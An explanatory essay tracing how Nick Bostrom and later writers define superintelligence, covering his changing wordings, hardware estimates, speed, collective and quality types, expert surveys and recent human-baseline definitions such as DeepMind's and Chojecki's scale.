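# Nick Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence and the debate over measuring AI against humans

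## How Bostrom defined superintelligence, from 1997 to 2014

Superintelligence means intelligence far beyond that of human beings. Most people who use the word today mean a possible future form of artificial intelligence (AI), and some write "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) to make that explicit. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that performs roughly as well as a person across most cognitive tasks. People usually define both terms by comparison with human ability, and later writers on superintelligence tend to start from Nick Bostrom's version of that comparison.

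According to Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom is a philosopher with a background in physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in the years around his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The AI research newsletter Import AI (2026) credits him with introducing many people to the idea of superintelligence.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. He called the result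 an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Bostrom kept Good's comparison with the cleverest people and his insistence on breadth, but dropped the requirement that a superintelligence be a machine.

### The wordings side by side

Bostrom's definition first appears in a draft dated 10 December 1997, when he was at the London School of Economics. Bostrom (1997) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and gives scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills as examples of fields. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) keeps this wording and adds that the definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and excludes companies. In *Ethical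 Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) instead writes that the intellect "vastly outperforms" the best human brains. His 2014 book tentatively defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ..." (p. 22, quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

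| Element | 1998 | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to excel | an intellect | any intellect | any intellect |
| Margin | "much smarter" | "vastly outperforms" | "greatly exceeds" |
| Human baseline | "the best human brains" | "the best human brains" | "humans" |
| Breadth | "practically every field", with three examples | "practically every field", with the same examples | "virtually all domains of interest" |
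| Left open | hardware, consciousness | hardware and, in a later aside, consciousness | hardware, consciousness |

In 2003, Bostrom changed his definition from being smarter than humans to outperforming them, which shifted attention from a trait to results. Checking whether a machine writes better proofs than people do doesn't require a theory of smartness. Bostrom never put a number on "much", "vastly" or "greatly", and the three words probably mean the same thing. Under any of them, a machine slightly better than the leading specialist in every field would be superhuman but not superintelligent.

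The change of baseline matters more, at least in theory. To beat the best human brains in practically every field, a machine has to beat the leading mathematicians at mathematics and the leading negotiators at negotiation, a standard no single person meets. The word "humans" by itself could mean typical people, and a machine could greatly exceed them at mathematics yet still be worse than a good graduate student.

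Bostrom probably did not mean to lower the threshold. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as the later book, still compared the machine with the best human brains. The 2014 book also contains a second formulation, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, in which a superintelligence would "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many broad areas of thought. This restores the comparison with the best minds, and "current" ties it to people as they are now, so enhanced brains in the future would not raise the threshold. But it also reduces the required breadth from virtually all domains to many. The book's two formulations therefore set somewhat different thresholds, and Wilks notes that Bostrom himself concedes the vagueness.

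"Practically" and "virtually" both allow exceptions, so a machine that failed at a few odd things would still count. The early examples of fields show that intelligence means more than skill at mathematics and science. In the 2009 essay, Bostrom said explicitly that by intelligence he meant a whole range of cognitive capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom. The 2014 sentence has no examples and adds "of interest" without specifying whose interest. An analyst can therefore ignore wine tasting, for example, but people can still disagree about what else to ignore.

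From the start, Bostrom allowed for a superintelligence that was a digital computer, an ensemble of networked computers or cultured cortical tissue, which makes his superintelligence a wider class than ASI. He set consciousness aside, and *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reproduces the 2014 sentences in which he explained why. Whether a superintelligence has experiences might matter greatly for moral questions, but his subject was what would bring one about and what would follow. He did not require any particular goals either. In 2003 he thought a superintelligence's highest goal could be to serve humanity or to make as many paperclips as possible. "General wisdom" therefore has to mean something like good judgement in pursuing whatever goals the system has.

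### Deep Blue, companies and the scientific community

Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does not meet Bostrom's 2003 definition for two reasons. It was smart only at chess, and Bostrom wrote that even at chess it was not vastly superior to the best humans. He did allow that "domain-specific" superintelligences might be worth studying. Erler and Müller put Deep Blue in that category, together with AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaZero is the safer example, given Bostrom's view of Deep Blue's margin over humans.

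Companies and the scientific community are harder to exclude, because they do things that no individual can. In 1998 Bostrom stated that they are not intellects, and in 2003 he explained that they are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects. He also excluded them because they do much worse than a single person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

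Bostrom's conversation example is a good one, but it concerns breadth, and a better-organised group might overcome that limitation. Lack of integration is a more basic reason to exclude organisations, but Bostrom offered no measure of it. He accepted networked computers, so having many parts cannot be disqualifying. The test must be how closely the parts work together, and a very well-run organisation might come close to qualifying. The question persists in the 2014 book, which recognises a collective type of superintelligence made up of many smaller intellects.

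### The brain as a measure of hardware

The 1998 paper was mainly a forecast, and there too Bostrom measured machines against people, this time by raw computing power. He multiplied four rough figures for the human brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

The exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, but at this level of precision only the exponent matters. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise.

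Bostrom took a lower estimate of the brain's computing power from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec compared the human retina, whose job engineers already knew how to do, with the computation that robot vision needs to find edges in an image. He scaled the result up to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 1,000 for each neuron, against a million on Bostrom's count. Bostrom saw no reason to think the retina more redundant than the cortex. If anything, he expected it to be less redundant, since evolution had probably optimised such a low-level task more thoroughly. But a builder can use the lower figure only after learning how to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with something that needs less computation.

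The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom used Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a regular interval, to estimate when machines would be fast enough. If power doubled every twelve months, they would reach Moravec's figure in 2004 and the higher one in 2015; if it doubled every eighteen months, they would do so in 2008 and 2024. AI researchers might wait up to another decade for access to such machines. Bostrom expected the software to come from copying the brain's learning rules and initial structure, and his "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough to do this in about fifteen years.

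Computers reached the lower hardware milestone on time. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom recorded that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. He had never claimed that hardware was enough, but brain-equivalent hardware turned out to be a poor guide to when brain-equivalent ability would arrive. In the same postscript he mentioned Blue Brain, a project to simulate neurons in much finer detail. Simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so estimates of the brain's capacity ranged over five orders of magnitude, depending on how much detail one thought necessary.

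### From human level to superintelligence

All these dates concern human-level AI. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect that superintelligence would follow. AIs would help build better AIs, which would in turn help build even better ones. Even with no progress in software, faster processors would make the same AI think faster, and after a few doublings it would be what he called weakly superintelligent, with roughly human abilities at much higher speed. People would invest heavily as the returns on each improvement rose. Artificial minds can also share skills in a way that people cannot, because once one AI excels in a field, others can copy its program or its connection strengths and skip the training.

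The argument from processors is the most secure of these but supports the weakest conclusion, since a fast mind of ordinary ability is not obviously "much smarter than the best human brains". The feedback loop could produce a much smarter mind, but that depends on how hard each further improvement is, which the 1998 paper does not estimate. Bostrom's later claims were nevertheless bolder. In 2003 he wrote that the last step might take days rather than years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he compared AI progress to a train that is likely to "swoosh right by" Humanville Station. The experts in the surveys he cites there thought an early arrival less likely than he did. Their combined median put the chance of superintelligence at 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty years.

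Bostrom was less confident about when superintelligence would arrive than the 1998 abstract suggests. The abstract introduces "the case for believing" in superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In a 2008 postscript, Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, since one could also make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

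### Why he wanted a threshold

Superhuman performance at particular tasks is common. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs win at chess. Bostrom gives these examples on p. 52 of the 2014 book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel reproduce, and then says that some profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board". As long as machines excel only at separate tasks, people still do the rest of the work, including inventing things. Good's argument about the last invention applies when a machine can do all of that work without people.

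This is a good reason to care about breadth but a weaker reason to require a margin over humans, because a machine can substitute for people once it is as good as they are. The passage on p. 52 therefore supports a threshold at AGI at least as well as one at superintelligence. Good's intelligence explosion requires even less, in principle, because a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start it.

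The two thresholds also use different people as their baseline. In the surveys that Bostrom cites, human-level machine intelligence means the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, whereas his own early definitions of superintelligence use the best people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, however, cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who considers general intelligence an abstract notion with no intrinsic link to human characteristics. He treats human-level AGI as a concrete target that is easier to test for.

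Bostrom's recent work relies much less on exact thresholds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expressly declines to define AGI or superintelligence precisely, because his argument does not depend on the distinction. He uses the terms almost interchangeably and recommends, in many scenarios, moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. The paper's simplest model does not need a precise definition because it weighs an assumed medical benefit against a risk, without comparing intellects. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, and x is the risk that launching it kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97%. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 working paper that appears in Longterm Wiki's copy of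 his home page, refers only to AGI in its title.

Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event in the 2026 paper, but he calls this a simplification in a footnote. He writes that there may be no specific moment of launch, and that the change may instead come through many incremental advances and deployments across the economy.

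## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's general definitions require a superintelligence to be much better than people, but they leave open how it is better. It might think faster, combine many minds, or understand things that people cannot. Bostrom distinguished speed from understanding in 1998 and added combined minds as a separate type in 2014.

### Weak and strong superintelligence

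Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, describes weak superintelligence as a human-like brain run at a higher clock speed, perhaps as an upload (a computer emulation of a particular human brain). A strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively smarter. A dog's brain would not become equivalent to a human brain no matter how much it was sped up, and some people think there could likewise be minds that no human brain could match at any speed. Bostrom reports this view without quite endorsing it, and warns that the distinction between weak and strong superintelligence might be "not at all clear-cut".

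The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had used the example of a dog five years earlier to separate "weak" from "strong superhumanity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would produce any human insight, though he acknowledged that rewiring the dog's mind first might change the answer.

The example shows that speed does not remove every limit on a mind. It is weaker evidence that people have a similar limit, because a person can write down intermediate results, invent notation and build tools. A thousand extra years might therefore get a person past obstacles that would permanently stop a dog.

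### Speed

In 2014 Bostrom replaced this pair with three types of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means something like several orders of magnitude. The simplest example is an uploaded human mind running on fast hardware.

Suppose an upload runs 1,000 times faster than the brain it copies. A year has 8,760 hours, so the upload gets through a year's thinking in 8.76 hours. The outside world seems to slow down by the same factor, and if a colleague takes ten seconds to answer a question, the upload waits for what feels like nearly three hours. At a million times human speed, an eight-hour working day would hold about 900 years of thought, which Bostrom rounds up to a millennium. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024)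 reproduces the passage in which he imagines a mind running at 10,000 times normal speed and watching a teacup fall for several hours. (A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, so an hour and a quarter would be closer.)

Bostrom thought such speeds possible because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, whereas a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Signals also travel along nerve fibres at no more than 120 metres a second, while an optical link carries them at the speed of light.

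These ratios do not mean that an upload would think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. On Bostrom's higher estimate of the brain's power, 10¹⁷ operations a second, a single 2 GHz processor doing one operation per cycle would need about a year and a half to simulate one second of thought. A fast upload would therefore need many processors working in parallel. The high clock rate helps most with steps that have to follow one another, since the brain can fit little more than a hundred such steps into anything it does in under a second.

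Wilks objects that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. That does not count against Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to do everything a human intellect can. His stronger objection is that a person with a superfast mind would still turn the pages of a telephone directory at normal speed, because their hands would be no faster. Bostrom in effect accepted this, since he expected a speed superintelligence to prefer digital work or to act through tiny machines, whose parts can move faster than human limbs.

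Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, mentions in *Superintelligence 6* the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that faster thinking would not speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Suppose a research project takes nine months of thinking and three months of waiting for cell cultures to grow. An upload running 1,000 times faster would do the thinking in about seven hours but still wait three months for the cultures, so the project would go only about four times faster.

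### Collective

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across a wide range of general areas. Bostrom counts companies, academic fields and countries as collective intelligences, but none is close to being a collective superintelligence. Collective intelligences do best on problems with parts that people can solve in parallel and check separately. For example, different engineers can work on different components of a spacecraft, and different staffs can run the restaurants of a hamburger chain. A group can improve by adding members, finding better ones or organising them better.

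Collective superintelligence would require an enormous improvement over today's collective intelligence. Bostrom says a 50% increase in world population would not be enough, but he thinks a planet with our technology and a million times our population would qualify. If one person in every 10 billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at the same time.

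PhilGoetz, commenting on Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, doubted that achievement grows with population in this way. By his count from four lists of major advances, advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about the same factor. He blamed the scientific community's limited ability to notice and spread good work. Other readers thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. He had not put his data online, so the figures are only suggestive. Both explanations imply that a million times as many people would achieve much less than a million times as much, though Bostrom's example requires only a very large gain.

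Even a group of equally able members gains only on the part of a task that they can share out. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) draws a parallel between teams of AI agents and Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If n workers can share a fraction p of the work, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

When 90% of the work is divisible, ten workers finish about 5.3 times faster than one, and no number of workers can finish more than ten times faster. These figures leave out the time workers spend communicating, so real groups do worse.

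Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much this matters for AI agents. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily, teams with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which later steps depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Team members had to compress what they knew into messages, and coordination used computation that a single agent could spend on the problem. Agents working independently also amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. Because these results come from 2025 models and a fixed budget, they are better evidence of which tasks suit a team than of how good a team could become.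 *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise reports that efficiency does not scale linearly with the number of agents, and suggests that structured coordination can help by limiting the overhead.

Bostrom expected digital collectives to avoid some of these costs. AIs that run the same program could copy one another's skills and share a single goal. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that an AI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, which would reduce the need for layers of management. But it leaves open how much a group of near-identical models can gain from working together the way human specialists do.

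Bostrom also says that a collective superintelligence need not be wise. A huge, well-coordinated organisation could invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, yet neglect a danger that destroys it. This departs from his 1998 definition, which listed general wisdom among the fields a superintelligence must excel in.

### Quality

A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". Nobody has experience of minds above the human range, so Bostrom explains the idea by looking at minds that lack something most people have.

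Bostrom explains quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals. Some large animals, including elephants and whales, probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, and ants live in large, well-ordered societies. None of these animals has complex structured language or much capacity for long-term planning or abstract reasoning. Many distinctively human abilities are well developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, so large populations cannot explain them either. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference between humans and other animals comes from particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in intelligence as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

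Bostrom also draws a comparison with people who lack one particular ability, such as those with congenital amusia, who cannot hum or recognise simple tunes but function normally in most other respects. Their general intelligence does not make up for the missing circuitry. He infers that all humans may lack the circuitry for some valuable talents, and that a set of new mental modules as useful as those for language would make us superintelligent.

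These comparisons are good evidence that minds differ in more than speed and numbers. They are weaker evidence that another step of the same size is possible. Language allowed people to accumulate knowledge over generations, and there may be no further ability that matters as much. Quality is also the hardest advantage to measure. Ten times the speed has a clear meaning, but Grace points out that it is not obvious how to multiply the quality of an intellect by ten.

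The distinction matters for safety proposals. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* considers restricting an AI's memory, clock speed and electricity to keep it at or below human level. It notes that a system held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three types by their "direct reach", meaning what a system can do with the abilities it already has. Other things being equal, a speed superintelligence is best at tasks that require a long series of sequential steps, and a collective superintelligence at tasks that divide into parts or call for many kinds of expertise. Quality matters most for problems whose parts are too interdependent to solve or check separately. His example is *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone and which an office full of hack writers might never have matched.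 Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable type, but he doesn't rank the three definitively, because so much depends on how fast, how large or how much smarter a particular system is.

Grace argues that speed makes a collective almost unnecessary. If 1,000 researchers work for a year, and one upload works for the same year at 1,000 times human speed, the group and the upload each do 1,000 years of thinking. But the researchers have to divide the task into parallel parts and spend more effort communicating, and none of them is as fast as the upload. So a fast system seems able to do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. The one counterexample she could think of is that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but she answers that a single fast system could also use varied approaches at different times.

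This works only if "comparable" covers knowledge as well as speed. An upload of one chemist would have to learn the specialities of the other 999 researchers and remember them through centuries of subjective time. Bostrom's argument about quality suggests that some of those researchers might also have talents the chemist could not acquire by studying. With those qualifications, Grace's argument is sound, and it helps explain why large organisations can seem both clever and slow. Her example is a person stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company applied its own intelligence months or years earlier, when it hired and trained that employee.

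A system's indirect reach includes what it could do after building other systems. According to Bostrom, all three types of superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology needed to create the others. Wilks finds this odd because, he says, AI has improved through better theories and algorithms and greater capacity, and faster processors have not improved it by themselves. But a fast mind could spend its extra time doing research and find the better theories itself, so Bostrom's claim does not require speed to turn into quality automatically. He does need to assume that minds of human quality can work out how to build better ones. He recognises this, and gives present-day humanity the same indirect reach only on the supposition that people can eventually create some form of superintelligence.

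*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) reserves the term AGI for something far more capable than a person. It argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because an AGI could take all three of Bostrom's forms. This conclusion does not follow if AGI means roughly human performance, because a single copy running at human speed has none of the three advantages. But more hardware might be enough to supply them. Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to superintelligence.

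### Different baselines for different types

The three types also use different human baselines, and the book introduces another when it discusses how quickly a machine might improve.

| Term in the 2014 book | What the system has to exceed |
|---|---|
| Speed superintelligence | a human mind, by several orders of magnitude in speed |
| Quality superintelligence | a human mind, by at least the gap between humans and chimpanzees |
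| Collective superintelligence | every present cognitive system, including organisations |
| Strong superintelligence (p. 63) | the combined ability of all humanity, by a wide margin |

Bostrom defines the threshold for collective superintelligence relative to the early twenty-first century. He has to choose a date because humanity's collective ability has grown so much. The world's population is at least a thousand times what it was in the Pleistocene, and people have since built cities and invented writing and printing. He says humanity today might already be close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

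The diagram on p. 63, which Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 6*, shows a machine rising through several levels. The human baseline is a representative adult with the information and technology available in developed countries. Higher up, the machine matches all of humanity combined, and strong superintelligence lies well above that. Along the way, the machine may pass a "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. This use of "strong" differs from the 1998 usage, under which a mind qualified if it was better than ours in kind. Such a mind could still be less capable than eight billion people working with their existing institutions.

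In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies from his definition of superintelligence partly because they are not intellects. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence covers a "system" composed of intellects if it performs well enough, so a company could qualify in principle but does not perform well enough.

In the reading group's discussion, Grace objected that a threshold is of little use in an argument if it differs between kinds of entity. If something special happens when an AI reaches a certain level of intelligence, she argued, something similar should happen when an organisation reaches it. She could not tell from the book whether Bostrom thought organisations were already superintelligent by the standard he applied to individual minds.

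Another participant replied that the definitions are rough and that Bostrom has a narrower concern, which is that people will build something outside humanity that can vastly outperform the entire human race and that no rival can stop. Walmart and South Korea are more versatile than any individual, but neither is likely to become unbeatable soon or to improve itself explosively. On this reading, a system should be compared with the humans alive when it appears. A machine built in 2100 that outclassed the people of 2014 but not those of 2100 would be of little interest.

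The reply is probably right about Bostrom's priorities. Grace's notes on a later chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, describe a set of "superpowers" that a system has only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. But this means much of her objection is right. Arguing that people could lose control to a machine requires comparing it with humanity as a whole, and a system could fit one of the three types without coming close to that level. The reply also conflicts with the diagram on p. 63, where Bostrom fixes both human levels at about 2014, so the machine of 2100 could still count as a strong superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues avoid having to separate individuals from groups by using large groups of experts as their baseline.

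Grace then asked why organisations would not also improve themselves explosively, since the arguments for an AI doing so don't seem to depend on it being software. The book's answer is that people already put vast effort into improving organisations, which raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Organisations run by people also have to work at human speed, whereas programmers can edit and copy software quickly. This is a reasonable basis for treating organisations and AI differently, but it concerns how easily a system can improve, which none of Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence mentions.

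## Later definitions that keep humans as the reference point

Most later definitions of superintelligence keep Bostrom's comparison with people. This is reasonable because humans are the only known example of a mind that can prove theorems, run a business, settle a quarrel and learn a new trade, and no agreed theory of intelligence supplies another standard. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) write that it is unclear what intelligence is and whether it can be compared along a single dimension, so they asked instead what a machine could do in human professions.

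Researchers can also test the comparison by giving the same work to a machine and to specialists, then having someone else grade the results without knowing who did which. Without the specialists' results, the machine's score means little, because a program that answers 70% of a set of legal questions correctly might be better or worse than a practising lawyer.

The best argument for a human baseline is that people care about whether machines outperform them. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025, lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment among the concerns about superintelligence. These risks depend on how well people can do the same work as machines and how well they can resist them. Even a perfect absolute measure of machine ability would not show whether machines could make people obsolete or disempower them unless it was also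 applied to humans.

But the two concerns require different baselines, so a definition that suits one may be wrong for the other. An employer compares a machine with the person who would otherwise get the job, while judging the danger of losing control requires comparing the machine with humanity as a whole.

### What two surveys asked

The surveys that Bostrom cites in his 2014 book date from 2012 and 2013, when he and Müller sent a questionnaire to 549 people and received 170 responses. They approached participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI, members of a Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited AI researchers. To avoid loaded terms such as AGI, they used the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" for AI that could match a typical human in most professions. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom conceded that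 they perhaps should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work. A machine that could do only a few very common jobs might meet just the second standard.

They then asked how soon there would be a machine that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". "Every human" is a higher baseline than the 2014 book's "humans", but "most professions" is narrower than "virtually all domains of interest". A machine that was useless in a third of professions could qualify. The respondents were therefore forecasting something slightly different from what the book defines.

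The combined medians given earlier, 10% within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty, depend heavily on who answered. Participants in the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the responses, gave medians of 15% for two years and 90% for thirty. The most-cited researchers gave 5% and 50%. The survey is a useful record of what these groups thought, but its combined medians do not represent AI researchers in general.

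The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a much more specific milestone for AGI. The institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. Running the system can cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The standard is the professional's performance in 2025, so better-equipped professionals in later years would not raise it.

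The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the survey's panellists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. An expert who held both median views would put the overall chance by 2050 at about 40%, because the 2050 date assumes the milestone comes this century.

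These dates are not directly comparable with the median of 2040 that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The 2026 milestone covers every non-physical occupation, whereas the earlier survey required only most professions, even for superintelligence. But the newer milestone leaves out physical work and does not require a large margin over the best people. A footnote in the institute's report describes the milestone differently, as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a considerably harder target than the 90th percentile, which 10,000 people exceed in a profession with 100,000 members.

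### Experts with the technology of 2010

Fixing human performance at a particular date solves a problem that Genewein and colleagues discuss at more length in *From AGI to ASI*. They set AGI at the level of the median person, which corresponds to "Competent AGI" in *Levels of AGI*. This earlier Google DeepMind framework rates systems by how well and how broadly they perform. The lowest of its five levels, "Emerging", means matching unskilled humans, according to the AI evaluation organisation METR. At the highest level, a system outperforms individual experts.

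Genewein and colleagues set an even higher bar for ASI. It must have superhuman abilities across "virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity" and outperform large groups of experts as well as individuals. AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting protein structures, do not qualify because each excels in only one domain. A collective of millions of copies of one AI could qualify as a single ASI.

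Human ability is a difficult reference point because education, textbooks and better tools keep making people more capable. Bostrom tied collective superintelligence to the early twenty-first century for this reason. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case: if people may use any technology they can invent, they could build an ASI and have it do the task. Humans would then always reach the level of ASI, and no machine could exceed them.

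Genewein and colleagues close this loophole by specifying both the people and their equipment. An ASI has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and cultural artefacts available in 2010. It also has to work perhaps ten or more times faster. With 30,000 experts, the humans would put in 300,000 years of work, and the machine would have to do better in about one year. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group of this size with 2010 technology could not build an ASI first.

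Adding people does not always help, as the earlier discussion of collectives showed. The definition allows for this by comparing the machine with the best that a large group could achieve, whether through a team of the ideal size or through its best individual. On a problem that nobody can divide up, the machine may in effect be compared with one brilliant person.

This is the most careful human baseline of any definition discussed here, and a fixed date is clearly better than a moving one. But the fixed date also gives the machine an advantage, because it can draw on discoveries people have made since 2010. Some of its lead over the experts would therefore come from the work of later humans.

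The definition also loses much of the testability that makes a human baseline attractive. Nobody can assemble 30,000 experts for ten years and take away their modern tools. Researchers would have to estimate what such a group could do, and the best evidence would come from problems that whole fields had already failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-built proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Such a result may show that a machine can outdo a field of specialists on one problem, but it is much weaker evidence that the machine can do so on virtually all tasks.

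They also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. This test is harder than it may seem, because people who work with a system can always ignore it and do the job themselves. The combination should therefore do at least as well as the people would alone, so if adding them makes no difference, the system must be at least as good as they are. A system that is better than the people overall could still fail the test, because they might help with the parts it does badly.

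Genewein and colleagues rejected this definition partly because it might set the bar much higher, if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the range of superintelligence. They also thought it would mislead readers, because even if humans could add no cognitive work, it would still take humans to use an ASI to produce things that humans find worthwhile. This second objection is more to the name than to the test. The test has the advantage of needing no fixed date, and researchers could also apply it to individual tasks now by comparing an AI working alone with the same AI working with people.

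Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, but does not surpass them, between AGI and ASI. They say this would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, though it falls short of their own definition. No person is an expert in everything, so such a system would have broader expertise than any individual without exceeding the best specialist in any field.

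### A reliable lead is not a large one

Genewein and colleagues describe the people in detail but give no number for how much better the machine's results must be. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does give one. The name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they can use. At the level Chojecki calls superintelligence, a system has to beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks tested, by a margin that he defines as

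m = (system's average score − experts' average score) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the two scores. The system passes if m is at least a threshold fixed in advance, and Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2.

Suppose the system leads by an average of 1 point out of 100 over 400 tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The denominator is 10 / √400 = 0.5, so the margin is 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the system passes. With only 100 tasks, the same lead would give a margin of 1 and the system would fail. With 40,000 tasks, a lead of 0.1 points would be enough.

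The denominator is a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average lead is. Dividing by it shows whether the lead is likely to be real, which matters because a machine might come out ahead by luck on a small test. But it does not show whether the lead is large. An evaluator could make a failing system pass by adding similar tasks, without improving the system. Dividing by s alone would avoid this, because the lead in the example would be a tenth of a standard deviation however many tasks there were. Someone would still have to decide how many standard deviations count as "greatly".

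Chojecki's scale has five further requirements, covering self-improvement, coordination, cost, innovation and an overall index. The index requirement comes closest to demanding a large margin, because the index has to be well above its value at the "full AGI" level. But the scores that make up the index are capped at 1, and Chojecki suggests setting that cap at the performance of an expert team or at the ceiling of a test. If evaluators choose the expert team, a system twice as good as the experts gets the same score as one that equals them.

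He also allows evaluators to use the best automated systems as the baseline instead of human experts, so that the baseline rises whenever someone builds a better system. He proves that, under certain conditions, a "baby AGI" will become superintelligent in a finite time. One condition is that its margin over the baseline keeps growing at some minimum rate until it reaches the threshold. This assumption is much of what a sceptic would dispute.

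### Companies, campaigns and legislation

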